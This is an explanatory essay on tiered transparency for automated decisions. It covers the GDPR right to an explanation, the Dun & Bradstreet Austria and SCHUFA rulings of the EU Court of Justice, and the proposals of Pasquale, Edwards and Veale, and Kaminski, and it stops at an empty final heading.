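# Tiered transparency for automated decisions: Pasquale, Edwards and Veale, and Kaminski on who should be told what

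## What are automated decisions, and what must people be told about them?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes without human involvement. For example, a lender's program refuses a loan, or an employer's program rejects an application that nobody at the firm has read. In many countries, the organisation that uses the software must disclose something about how it works. Tiered transparency is the view that what the organisation discloses should depend on who is asking. The person refused, a regulator, an outside auditor and the general public have different uses for information, and only some of them can be trusted with confidential information. Lawyers have done most of the work on this idea, and much of that work concerns European data protection law.

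One of the leading European cases began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract worth €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments, had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to tell her about the logic of the assessment. The company claimed trade secrecy before the Federal Administrative Court and lost in October 2019, but it still told her nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the company had already complied, and CK sued again. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to interpret the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the GDPR. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the resulting judgment, sets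 out these facts.

The company had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, although the score behind the refusal had evidently shown the opposite. She wanted to know which facts had counted against her and whether they were right. The Vienna court asked an expert what she would need at a minimum. The answer was her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data were given the same value. To check that all this was true, she would also need a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

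By that point the list would suit an auditor better than a phone customer. An auditor could use the formula and the other scores to test whether the system predicts unpaid bills at all, and whether its mistakes fall more heavily on women or on people at certain addresses. The supervisory authority (the public body that enforces data protection law) wants to know whether the company breaks the law across all its files, not only in CK's. A court has to decide whether the trade secret is real. A journalist may be interested in how many other people the same system has turned away, and not in CK's score.

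### Decisions, profiles and models

The ICO, the British data protection regulator, defines automated decision-making in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* as making a decision solely by automated means, without any human involvement. The GDPR's main rules on such decisions apply only to those with legal effects on the person or effects that are "similarly significant". The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

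Profiling differs from automated decision-making, though the two often occur together. It means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, movements or performance at work. A bank can profile an applicant and leave the decision to a loan officer, and a speed camera can trigger a fine without evaluating the driver's character or prospects. In CK's case, one company made a profile that led directly to another company's refusal of the contract. The Court of Justice had already held, in a 2023 case about a similar arrangement involving the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily.

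Credit scoring did not always need sophisticated software. In *Data Access and AI Explainability*, Pasquale (2025) gives the example of a scheme in which every applicant starts with 800 points and loses 25 for each late payment or credit inquiry on file. An applicant with three late payments and one inquiry scores 700 and can check the sum on paper. The company can state the rule because the programmers wrote it down.

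With machine learning, nobody writes the rule down. In supervised learning, a common form, engineers give a program many past cases and their outcomes, and the program adjusts a statistical model until its outputs fit those outcomes. They then apply the model to new people. Pasquale imagines a lender with 500 data points on each of 100,000 past borrowers, including websites visited, groceries, music playlists, and voting and arrest records. Of these borrowers, 80,000 repaid on time, 10,000 paid late and 10,000 defaulted. The model may show that people who buy detergent in bulk tend to repay, which no loan officer would have thought to ask about. Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), describe the logic of these models as implicit and usually not designed for people to understand.

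People make many of the choices behind an automated decision. Someone at the lender decides which data to collect, which odd values to discard as errors, and what counts as a good borrower. The definition of a good borrower matters because a customer who keeps paying late fees can earn the lender more than one who pays on time. A company can describe these choices in plain language even when it can't describe the model's arithmetic that way.

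### Why outsiders cannot see in

Opacity, the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its results, has at least three sources. Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished them in a 2016 article, and all three are present in the Vienna case.

Deliberate secrecy is the most familiar kind of opacity. A company knows how its system works but will not disclose it, perhaps to keep competitors from copying it. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, for example, argued that a trade secret relieved it of telling CK anything further. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps by its holder to keep it secret. A judge can examine these matters of fact, and a court order or an inspection by someone bound to confidentiality can overcome this kind of secrecy.

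More disclosure does not help people who lack the expertise to use it. If the company had sent CK its formula, she probably would not have understood the decision any better. The Court of Justice held that neither merely handing over a complex mathematical formula nor describing every step in detail satisfies the GDPR, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An expert working for a regulator could make good use of both.

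The complexity of the model itself is harder to deal with. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs may have no description that is both short and accurate. In that case, even the engineers who built it, with full access and training, cannot easily say why it scored one applicant below another. The Court held that the company still owes an explanation, however complicated the operations are, but whether it can give a good one is partly a technical question.

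### What the GDPR provides

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and gives most rights to the data subject, the person the data is about. Nearly all of the debate about automated decisions concerns a handful of GDPR provisions.

Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to notify people without waiting for a request. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit agencies usually do. Under both, the controller must disclose any automated decision-making that Article 22 covers, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and say what the processing means for the person and what consequences to expect. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same wording to give people a right to this information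 on request. A request can come after the decision, when there is a particular result to explain, so the same wording might require a different answer. Article 12 requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

Article 22 limits the decisions themselves by giving people a right not to be subject to any decision that is based "solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are broad. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must lay down suitable safeguards.

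Under two more articles, information goes to people other than the data subject. Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a documented review of risks before processing begins, when the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The GDPR does not require the controller to publish the result. Article 58(1)(e) entitles a supervisory authority to all the personal data and other information it needs for its work, and Article 54 binds the authority's members and staff to professional secrecy during and after their term of office. A controller therefore has a much weaker case for withholding trade secrets from the authority than from CK.

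EU legislators give their reasons in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles. Recital 63 says that the right of access should not harm trade secrets or intellectual property, but that these concerns should not result in a refusal to provide all information. Recital 71 lists safeguards for automated decisions, including a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", a phrase that does not appear in Article 22. A recital is not binding by itself. Judges can use it to interpret an article whose meaning is open, but not to create a duty that the articles lack. Edwards and Veale saw substantial legal uncertainty because the stronger protections appeared only in the recitals. Lawyers argued for years over whether the articles and recitals together amount to a right to an explanation. When the Court of Justice took up the question in 2025, it relied on recital 71 to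 interpret Article 15(1)(h).

Some of this text may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, and the member states agreed their own position on it in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that negotiations can start only once the European Parliament also has a position, and Rudl gives February as the expected date in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). A June draft of the member states' text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the general shape of Article 22 but loosens the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The draft would also make it easier for controllers to refuse access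 requests they regard as abusive, such as those made only to claim compensation afterwards.

### Older laws

All of these ideas predate 2016. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 let people learn what credit bureaus held on them. It also required a lender who refused credit because of a bureau's report to say so and name the bureau. The law developed around such files, and Pasquale points out that it still does not require disclosure of the data used in many kinds of algorithmic lending.

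France went further in 1978. Its law on computing and civil liberties prohibited court decisions that assessed a person's conduct on the basis of an automated profile. It also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Much of this passed into the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which restricted automated decisions and gave people access to the "logic involved" in them. A directive takes effect through national legislation, so the right varied by country, and few people used it. The GDPR, which replaced the directive, is a regulation and applies directly in every member state. Edwards and Veale cite the 1995 right to temper excitement about the GDPR, and the history does suggest that such a right can be law for two decades without much effect.

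### Transparency, accountability and tiers

Transparency means that outsiders can see how an organisation reached a decision, while accountability means that the organisation must answer for it to someone who can make it change. Transparency sometimes leads to accountability, but CK's case shows that it doesn't always. She had a right to information and a final judgment in her favour, yet more than five years later the Court of Justice was still settling what the company owed her. The information she did receive was misleading, and she had no means of testing it. Edwards and Veale find a similar pattern in the history of finance and credit, where transparency rights have not reliably brought people justice or an effective remedy.

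Decision-makers can also be held accountable when the public sees very little. A regulator may inspect a scoring model in confidence, find that it treats women unfairly and order the company to stop using it, and the people it scored may never see any of the formula. One of the harder questions about tiered transparency is whether that should satisfy them.

A tiered regime can vary the depth, audience and timing of disclosure. Depth runs from a bare notice that software makes the decisions to the full model and the data behind it. Disclosure can come before anyone uses the system, at the moment of decision, on request afterwards, or after a delay long enough for a secret to lose its value. The GDPR already contains a rough version of this, in which everyone whose data the controller processes gets general notice, those who ask get more, and the supervisory authority can get everything it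 needs. The 2025 judgment added that a controller that believes an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, set out an early and influential version of tiered transparency, which he called qualified transparency, in his book *The Black Box Society* (2015). In later work, he separates two easily confused claims, one to access the data an organisation holds about you and the other to an explanation of how it used that data. Pasquale also notes that unions and journalists, as well as the individuals who hold such rights, have learned to make use of them. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, and Michael Veale, a doctoral student in London when they wrote *Slave to the Algorithm*, doubt that explanations help the individuals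 who receive them very much. They would prefer better-built systems and outside bodies able to review those systems as a whole. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks that individual rights and the oversight of whole systems depend on each other. With the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri, she has proposed a multi-layered explanation, a linked set of accounts that runs from the system in general down to the single case.

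## Why did Frank Pasquale propose disclosing different things to different people?

Pasquale's idea began with search engines. In *Interview on the Black Box Society* (2014), published on the law blog Balkinization, he recalls that the main policy question about Google in the early 2000s seemed to be how to keep the law out of its way. He shared that optimism at first, but he also began collecting stories from people who felt Google had treated them unfairly, for example by making their sites disappear from its results.

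Pasquale (2010), in *Beyond Innovation and Competition*, retells the story of Neil Moncrief, who sold large men's shoes through a website called 2bigfeet.com. In November 2003, just before the Christmas shopping season, Google changed its algorithm, and the site dropped off the first page of results for searches like "big shoes". Moncrief contacted Google several times and said he never got an answer. Google claimed he might have hired a search engine optimiser (a consultant who works to raise a site's ranking) who had broken its rules, but it would not say exactly which rules. Pasquale compares this refusal to the US tax authority's practice of not publishing everything that makes it audit a tax return, because cheats would read the list too.

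Google therefore had a decent reason not to publish its rules, but a much weaker one for hiding them from an official who would keep them secret and could check whether Google had applied them honestly. Pasquale based his proposal for qualified transparency on this difference.

### A council with reading rooms

Pasquale argues that customers can't leave a search engine or internet provider over something they can't detect. He was answering the many scholars at the time who expected competition to discipline these companies because unhappy customers could leave. A search engine can lower a site's ranking, or a provider can slow its traffic, without anyone noticing. Comcast, then the largest broadband provider in the United States, interfered with file-sharing by creating fake data packets that appeared to come from the user. It took one customer six weeks of investigation to find out. Economists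 call services like these credence goods, meaning that buyers can't easily judge their quality even after using them.

Regulators could not easily check search results either. In 2002 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told search engines to separate paid results clearly from unpaid ones, but it did not systematically monitor them afterward. Pasquale points out that the agency could not enforce this guidance without learning how the engines rank pages, because it could not otherwise tell whether an "unpaid" result was really unpaid. He also wanted real-time monitoring, because companies may not keep the relevant data until a dispute arises, and agencies that start late often struggle to understand the technology.

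Lawsuits can fail to reveal how a system works. In a dispute over a US congressional election, about 18,000 electronic ballots recorded no vote in the race. The manufacturer of the voting machines invoked trade secrecy to stop the parties from examining the machines or their software, and the case ended without establishing the cause. Even when a judge allows an inspection, few plaintiffs can afford the experts, and the next court has to start over.

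Pasquale therefore proposed a permanent body, the Internet Intermediary Regulatory Council, to assist the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms. Its lawyers, engineers and programmers would investigate complaints from competitors and the public, and open inquiries of their own. They might study a company's confidential material in a "reading room", as a group and over several days if necessary, without removing any of it. The council would then report on suspect practices without revealing trade secrets, and refer disputes it could not settle to one of the two agencies. Someone like Moncrief would learn whether his complaint was fair without learning how to beat the algorithm.

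Pasquale found parts of this arrangement already in use elsewhere. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court handles US national security secrets in a controlled setting, and he saw no reason officials could not do the same with ranking formulas. The US advertising industry has a voluntary body that reviews the evidence for advertisers' claims and can refer those who ignore it to the FTC. More than 95 percent comply. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, comes closest to a tiered regime. It can inspect a company's premises and demand answers, while individuals can see and correct the information held on them. Pasquale did not decide whether the council he proposed should be public or private.

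The company's case for secrecy depends on the kind of secret it has. Pasquale contrasts search engines with Halliburton, an energy services company that critics accused of using extraction methods that might contaminate water. If the state published Halliburton's methods, they might lose all their commercial value, but the state could compensate the company. Publishing a search engine's methods could ruin the service itself, because spammers would use them to push their clients to the top of the results. Pasquale accepts this as an argument against telling everyone, but he thinks someone outside the company should be able to check the rules, because a business's place in the results matters too much to depend on secret ones. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose a test for deciding when disclosure should override such worries, who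 should receive it and in what form.

Pasquale had to justify making private companies disclose information. Google had persuaded some courts that its rankings were constitutionally protected opinions, but Pasquale replied that monitoring a company does not restrict what it may say. He also noted that search engines and internet providers owed much of their growth to laws that shielded them from defamation and copyright claims, and he thought some reporting duties were a small burden in return. He was more worried about a different objection. The legal scholar David Levine, discussing voting machines, had doubted that a body chosen by the government could be trusted to protect the public's interest in secret material. Pasquale conceded that any proposal like his would eventually have to address that doubt.

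### From websites to people

In 2011 Pasquale extended the argument to finance and health care, and suggested that a private company's duties of transparency should grow with its importance to everyone else. "The Scored Society" (Pasquale and Citron, 2014), an article on credit scores and other ratings of individuals, focused more on the person being scored. Pasquale wrote it with Danielle Citron, a law professor who specialises in privacy.

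They would give the FTC access to the data sets, source code and programmers' notes behind a scoring system, so that its technologists could test the system for bias and arbitrary results. The scored person would get notice, a chance to challenge the score and, ideally, an interactive tool for trying out changes to her credit history. She could use it to see whether paying off a particular debt would help, which the FTC would have little reason to ask. Pasquale still supports such a tool, and his 2025 book describes a "sandbox" in which a loan applicant could see whether, say, a 5 percent rise in income would change the outcome.

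### Depth, scope and timing

In *The Black Box Society*, Pasquale (2015) describes three ways disclosure can vary in a tiered regime. It can range from a cursory outline to a thorough account, from an audience of a few experts to the general public (he calls this the scope), and from immediate release to a delay of years or even decades. Because the three can vary separately, a legislator does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Pasquale ends the book by demanding that important decisions about finance and communications become intelligible "soon, to independent reviewers", and part of a public record over the years and decades to come.

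One of Pasquale's examples shows the harm that delayed disclosure can do. During the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rescued banks on terms that it largely kept secret. Journalists did not uncover the full scale of the rescue until late 2011, well after Congress had passed its main financial reform, so the public could not use the information in the debate where it mattered most. A delay long enough to protect a secret can also shield the people who made a bad decision, so someone has to be able to see the information in the meantime.

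Pasquale accepts many kinds of secrecy. Security agencies should not tell terrorists what they look for, banks should not reveal their customers' balances, and employers should not film people in the bathroom. He objects that the law closely guards companies' secrets while leaving individuals exposed, so a lender may know a great deal about an applicant who knows almost nothing about the lender. He calls this a one-way mirror. Publishing everything could make this imbalance worse if a scoring company's files included the personal data of everyone it had scored.

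Full secrecy fails because nobody outside can correct a mistake. Pasquale observes that most drivers don't understand their engines but can tell whether the car gets them where they are going. Someone with a poor credit score has no similar way to tell whether the score is right. The score may also lead to a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default, and the default then looks like proof that the score was right.

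### Finance after 2008

Pasquale has never thought that disclosure alone would restrain powerful companies. He distinguishes three ways companies can keep outsiders ignorant. They can lock information away, rely on legal duties of confidentiality, or obfuscate, for example by answering an investigator's request with 30 million pages. Disclosure rules counter the first two, but they can make obfuscation worse.

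Pasquale's main example is banking. An investment prospectus can run to hundreds of pages and refer to other documents, which refer to still others and may contradict one another. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a huge law that overhauled banking regulation. Three years later the law professor Frank Partnoy and the journalist Jesse Eisinger tried to find out what was inside America's banks. A hedge fund manager told them that no major institution's financial statements gave "a meaningful clue" about its risks. When they asked a former member of the board that sets US accounting standards whether he trusted bank accounting, he answered, "Absolutely not." Both sources read accounts for a living, so the public's lack of expertise was not the only problem.

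Pasquale concludes that financiers responded to transparency rules by making transactions more complicated. When this brings no substantial gain in efficiency, he wants regulators to go well beyond disclosure and limit the complexity itself. He suggests that deals too complex to explain to outsiders may be too complex to allow. This would be hard for regulators, who would have to distinguish useful complexity from the kind that only hides risk. But unless regulators have some power of this sort, a company could satisfy every tier of disclosure with material that no one in any tier can understand.

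Weak penalties also undermine oversight. The FTC described a $22.5 million fine against Google as a record, but Pasquale estimated that it equaled about four hours of the company's revenue. He partly blames secrecy for such small fines, because people cannot get angry about conduct they don't understand, and politicians who face no anger have little reason to raise the fines. The public tier can therefore build political support for enforcement, which confidential inspection cannot do. A regulator may lack that support even when it has all the information it needs.

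### Two rights for the individual

In his 2025 book Pasquale concentrates on the person whom the software judges. He covers two separate rights against companies, data access and explainability, which he groups as information access rights. Data access includes a right to copy the data for one's own purposes, and explainability covers profiles as well as decisions. He leaves out the state's own use of data, because the law governing it is largely separate and he had dealt with the subject in *The Black Box Society*. He also leaves out general disclosure duties, such as those the EU's Digital Services Act places on online platforms, because companies owe these whether or not an individual asks.

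US credit law treats access to data and access to reasons separately. If a credit card company cuts a customer's limit because of what she bought with the card, it is using its own data and not a credit bureau's, so the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives her no right to see it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies wherever the data came from, and entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. An applicant can therefore get reasons without the data behind them, which makes it hard to check whether they are true. Someone with a complete copy of her file, on the other hand, can't tell from it which entries affected the decision.

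Pasquale justifies both rights by pointing to three problems with data. The first is inaccuracy. The sociologist Mary Ebeling had a miscarriage in 2011, and for years afterwards companies approached her more than eighty times, sending baby formula, nappy samples and offers of children's life insurance. She traced many of these approaches to a data broker's false inference that she had a child, which had spread through numerous databases far faster than anyone could correct it. Credit reports contain errors too. The FTC found mistakes in at least 20 percent of a large sample it examined in the early 2010s. Slightly more than one consumer in ten saw their score change after the credit bureaus made corrections, and for about one in twenty the change was more than 25 points. Pasquale estimates that over 10 million Americans may have been refused credit or offered worse terms because of such errors.

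Accurate data can still be inappropriate to use. Pasquale borrows from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that privacy depends on context, so information that people give for one purpose may be quite wrong to use for another. How ill someone is should affect their medical care, but if it also affects whether they get a loan or a job, illness leads to poverty. Lenders have strong reasons to ignore such boundaries because almost any information may help a prediction. One Singapore-based lender used more than 12,000 data points from social websites. Pasquale worries that people will start to drop their poorer friends online in case the friendship lowers their score.

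Discrimination can persist even when every entry in a person's file is accurate and looks relevant. A health care algorithm allocated too little care to Black patients because it relied on data about past spending. A landlord who wanted to exclude Latino tenants could instruct software to mark down applicants from industries where many Latinos work. Access rights help least directly with this kind of discrimination, because one applicant's file cannot show how the system treats everyone else. People would have to pool their files, or a regulator would have to examine the whole system.

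### Who counts the benefits?

Businesses object that these rights are expensive. A company has to document which data went into each decision, find the right records when someone asks, and explain the result to a person who may not use the explanation. Some experts add that the newest systems make it impossible to track all the data behind an output, let alone explain the output. Pasquale had accepted part of the objection in 2015. He wrote that software can act on a copyright complaint in milliseconds, and that a human who considers whether the use was fair will take longer. He expected companies to pass the expense on to their customers.

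In *The Black Box Society*, Pasquale answered companies' complaints about cost partly by questioning who produces the estimates. Wall Street firms had repeatedly paid for studies that predicted disaster from regulation, and he cited the law professor John Coates, who doubts that cost-benefit analysis can reliably predict the effects of financial rules. Pasquale also thought that accountability might create jobs, because it requires human judgment. This doesn't help his case much, because the wages for those jobs are among the costs that companies complain about.

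The 2025 book makes a better argument. Pasquale observes that economic assessments of data protection tend to quantify the costs and mention the benefits only occasionally. A company can add up what it spends on answering requests, but it is much harder to put a price on the relief of someone who no longer has to wonder what is in her file, or on preventing an abuse because the company knew people could look. Many of the benefits also go to people who never made a request. Gig workers have used access rights to strengthen their position against the platforms they work for, consumers have used their own data to bring claims over allegedly fraudulent sales of securities, and journalists have exposed practices that affect everyone a company keeps records on.

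None of this proves that the benefits exceed the costs. An unmeasured benefit may be small, and the balance probably differs between a credit bureau with files on most of the population and a small shop with a mailing list. But an assessment that compares the cost of each request only with its value to the person who made it leaves out much of what Pasquale thinks the right is for.

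## Does EU data protection law give a right to an explanation?

In the EU, nobody doubted Pasquale's right of data access, because Article 15 of the GDPR plainly lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. But lawyers argued for more than eight years about whether people could also make a company explain an automated decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that they could, in the case of CK, the woman refused a phone contract in Vienna.

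The dispute mattered to companies choosing software. If the law requires only a general account of how scoring works, a lender can write one notice and send it to everyone. If each refused applicant can demand an explanation of her own refusal, the lender must be able to find out why its model scored her as it did, which is difficult with some models.

### Announced in 2016, denied in 2017

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, both then at Oxford, told an audience of machine-learning researchers that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", which would let a person ask why an algorithm had reached its decision about them. They suggested that an adequate answer would at least show how the inputs related to the prediction, so that one could tell which features counted most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority. Goodman and Flaxman saw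 this mainly as a challenge for engineers and spent little time on which part of the GDPR created the right.

Newspapers and government bodies soon repeated the claim that the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR contained no such right.

An explanation of an automated decision can describe how the system works in general, such as the types of data it considers and the categories in its decision tree. It can also explain why the system reached one particular decision, including how much each feature counted in that person's case. Before a decision, a company can only describe the system, because there is no result to explain. Afterwards it can do both.

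Wachter and colleagues used credit scoring as their example. Before scoring an applicant, a company can tell her what kinds of data it uses, that lenders will use the score, and that the score may affect her interest rate. Afterwards, it can also tell her the score, which of her data it considered and how it weighted them. Recital 71 clearly refers to this later, individual kind of explanation, because it contains the phrase "the decision reached". Wachter and colleagues looked for a binding article that required the same thing and considered three candidates.

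Article 22 doesn't list explanation among its minimum safeguards for automated decisions. The European Parliament had proposed including it there, but the final text mentions it only in the recital. Wachter and colleagues took this as a sign that legislators had left it out of the article on purpose.

Articles 13 and 14 require "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the controller normally has to provide it around the time it obtains the data. The controller usually hasn't made a decision by then, so it can only describe the system.

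Article 15 was harder to dismiss, because a person can use it after the decision. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, including the forward-looking reference to the "envisaged consequences" of the processing. They also relied on how national courts had treated the same right under the 1995 directive. In 2014, for instance, Germany's highest civil court held that the credit agency SCHUFA had to reveal which personal data went into a score, but not how it had weighted them. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR gave people only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system functions.

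Even if a right to an explanation had existed, it would have covered only the decisions that fall under Article 22. It was not clear whether that article prohibited those decisions or only allowed people to object to them. If it only allowed objections, a company could automate its refusals until somebody objected.

Wachter and colleagues worried that the GDPR might be "toothless" and proposed legislative changes to strengthen it before it began to apply.

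### Meaningful to whom?

The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later in 2017 that Articles 13 to 15 already contained a right to an explanation, whatever one called it. The articles require "meaningful" information, which they argued must be meaningful to the data subject, who usually has no technical training. At a minimum, they thought, the information should let her exercise her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

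They also rejected the sharp distinction between explaining the system and explaining a single decision. If you know exactly how a system works and what data went into it, you can work out why it produced a given result. This is true of a simple points scheme like the one in Pasquale's example. Wachter and colleagues had already accepted this for simple models that a company fully discloses.

The argument is weaker for machine learning, because an applicant could do nothing with a complete description of the model, and a short one would leave out why it refused her in particular. Selbst and Powles's case therefore rested mostly on the purpose of the information. They also had a good answer to the argument from the drafting history. A legislator might drop a phrase because they oppose it or because they think another article already covers it, and we can't tell which from the final text.

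Meanwhile, the EU's data protection regulators had adopted joint guidelines in October 2017, which they revised in February 2018. They told controllers to find simple ways of giving people the rationale behind a decision or the criteria used to reach it. The regulators reasoned that people can only challenge a decision if they understand how the controller made it and on what basis. But they also said that Article 15 concerned the envisaged consequences of the processing rather than an explanation of a particular decision, so either side could quote the guidelines.

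Bryan Casey, Ashkon Farhangi and Roland Vogl argued in 2019 that scholars had paid too much attention to the wording of the GDPR's articles and too little to the authorities that enforce them. Those authorities wrote the guidelines, and they also investigate companies and can fine them up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company facing such fines would probably follow the guidelines without waiting for a court to confirm them. Kaminski also argued in 2019 that the GDPR uses broad terms on purpose and leaves regulators to fill them in, so a lawyer who reads only the articles will misjudge what companies have to do. She also thought a right to contest a decision made little sense without some explanation of it.

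These arguments were stronger as predictions of how companies would behave than as evidence of what the law required. Guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which could have found that the regulators' guidelines went beyond the law.

### When is a score a decision?

The first major ruling concerned who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about the data it held, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not say which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it only sent scores to its business partners, and that they made the decisions.

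If that argument had succeeded, people in OQ's position would have had little hope of an explanation. The lender makes the final decision but usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA knows, but it would have had no duty to explain it under Article 15(1)(h), which applies to automated decisions. The two companies could therefore have avoided the duty by dividing the work between them.

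In December 2023 the Court closed this gap. It interpreted "decision" broadly and held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A credit agency whose scores are used this way must therefore comply with Article 22 and answer requests about the logic involved. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not anyone objects, which removed the ambiguity that Wachter and colleagues had found.

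The court did not say how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A lender that rejects everyone below a fixed threshold clearly relies on it enough. It is less clear whether the ruling applies when a loan officer considers the score alongside a payslip and an interview, and an applicant may find it hard to prove how much weight the officer gave to each.

### What the company owes CK

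The Vienna court had sent its questions about CK's case to the Court of Justice, which received them in 2022 and put them on hold until it had decided SCHUFA. The Court of Justice then asked whether the Vienna court still needed an answer, and the Vienna court said it did. SCHUFA had settled who might owe an explanation, but not what the explanation had to contain.

Dun & Bradstreet Austria's statement about equal weighting would not have let CK work out anything about her score, although it sounds like an explanation. Even if age and address counted equally, she would still have needed to know which of them scored badly.

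The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether CK was entitled to the kind of information its expert had listed. Among other things, it asked whether the company had to disclose the influence of each input on her rating and explain why she had received that rating. It also asked whether the information had to enable her to contest the decision "in a real, profound and promising way".

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful" and compared translations of the GDPR. The word is closer to "useful" in some versions, such as the French and Dutch, and closer to "important" in the Spanish and Polish. The English and German words can suggest that information is both intelligible and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be useful and important as well as easy to understand. It also read "logic involved" broadly, as covering all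 relevant information about the procedure and principles used to turn personal data into a result.

The Court's main argument, in paragraphs 55 to 58 of the judgment, is that people receive this information chiefly so that they can give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, as Article 22 entitles them to do. They can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Recital 71 says that they must be able to obtain an explanation. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them.

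The Court's interpretation covers both kinds of explanation that Wachter and colleagues had distinguished. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets CK understand which of her personal data it used. A general description of how credit scoring usually works would not be enough. The company cannot use complexity as an excuse, but the Court did not say what should happen if the company itself cannot work out why a model reached a result. A strict reading would hold the company responsible for that failure.

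The Court ruled that neither a bare formula nor a description of every step would be a sufficient explanation. It quoted the regulators' guidelines, which say that controllers do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. If a formula had been enough, a company could have sent it to CK and left her to find an expert to interpret it.

In paragraph 62 the Court suggested that the Vienna court could instead find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. Researchers call such a statement a counterfactual explanation, and software can generate one without revealing the whole model. For example, the company might tell a refused customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address two years longer. She could then check whether the company had the right date for her move, or argue that someone who has just moved is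 no worse at paying phone bills.

Counterfactuals also have limits. Several changes might each have reversed the refusal, and a company could mention the most innocent one. If the model also gives women lower scores, a customer who is told only about her address will never find out. Perhaps with this in mind, the Court said only that the Vienna court *could* accept such an explanation in a case like CK's, not that a counterfactual is always enough.

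The Court dealt separately with the favourable score that CK had received. If the company had failed to send CK the profile it supplied to the phone operator, she could demand that profile under her ordinary right of access, since a score about her is personal data. But the company must also explain why the two results differed, as part of the logic involved, and it cannot meet this duty by explaining a score that nobody used.

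### Who sees the trade secrets?

The other half of the judgment concerns material that the company does not want CK to see. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would put a business or trade secret at risk. The Court held that the GDPR does not let a member state decide the outcome in advance, because the competing rights have to be weighed in each case.

The company cannot do the weighing itself, so it must hand the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court. Either can give the data subject full or partial access.

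The Court based this procedure on its earlier judgment in *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), on evidence in civil litigation. There it held that a national judge may need to see personal data to decide whether the other party should have them, and can then release as much as that party needs for an effective remedy. In CK's case the Court applied the same approach to supervisory authorities and trade secrets.

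The result is a tiered regime much like the one Pasquale wanted. CK gets a short explanation she can understand. The authority or court gets the material behind it if the company claims that part of it is confidential. Competitors and the general public get nothing from this procedure. The expert's list would therefore have to be divided. CK can have her own data, and the Vienna court may decide that she needs some of the values and intervals to understand the result. Other customers' scores would go to the authority or court first, because they are those customers' personal data.

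A tier in between could also exist. In lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, the EU's trade secrets directive lets courts limit access to confidential documents to a small group of people, which must include at least one individual from each side and that side's lawyers. The Vienna court had this rule in mind when it sent its questions to the Court of Justice. A similar arrangement would let CK's lawyer test the company's claims without making them public. The Court of Justice neither required this nor ruled it out.

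It also left unclear when a company has to send the material it withholds to the authority. If the company has to do so every time, the authority might receive far more scoring models than its staff can read. If the company can wait until somebody complains, it may be able to withhold almost anything from the many people who never complain.

### What the ruling left open

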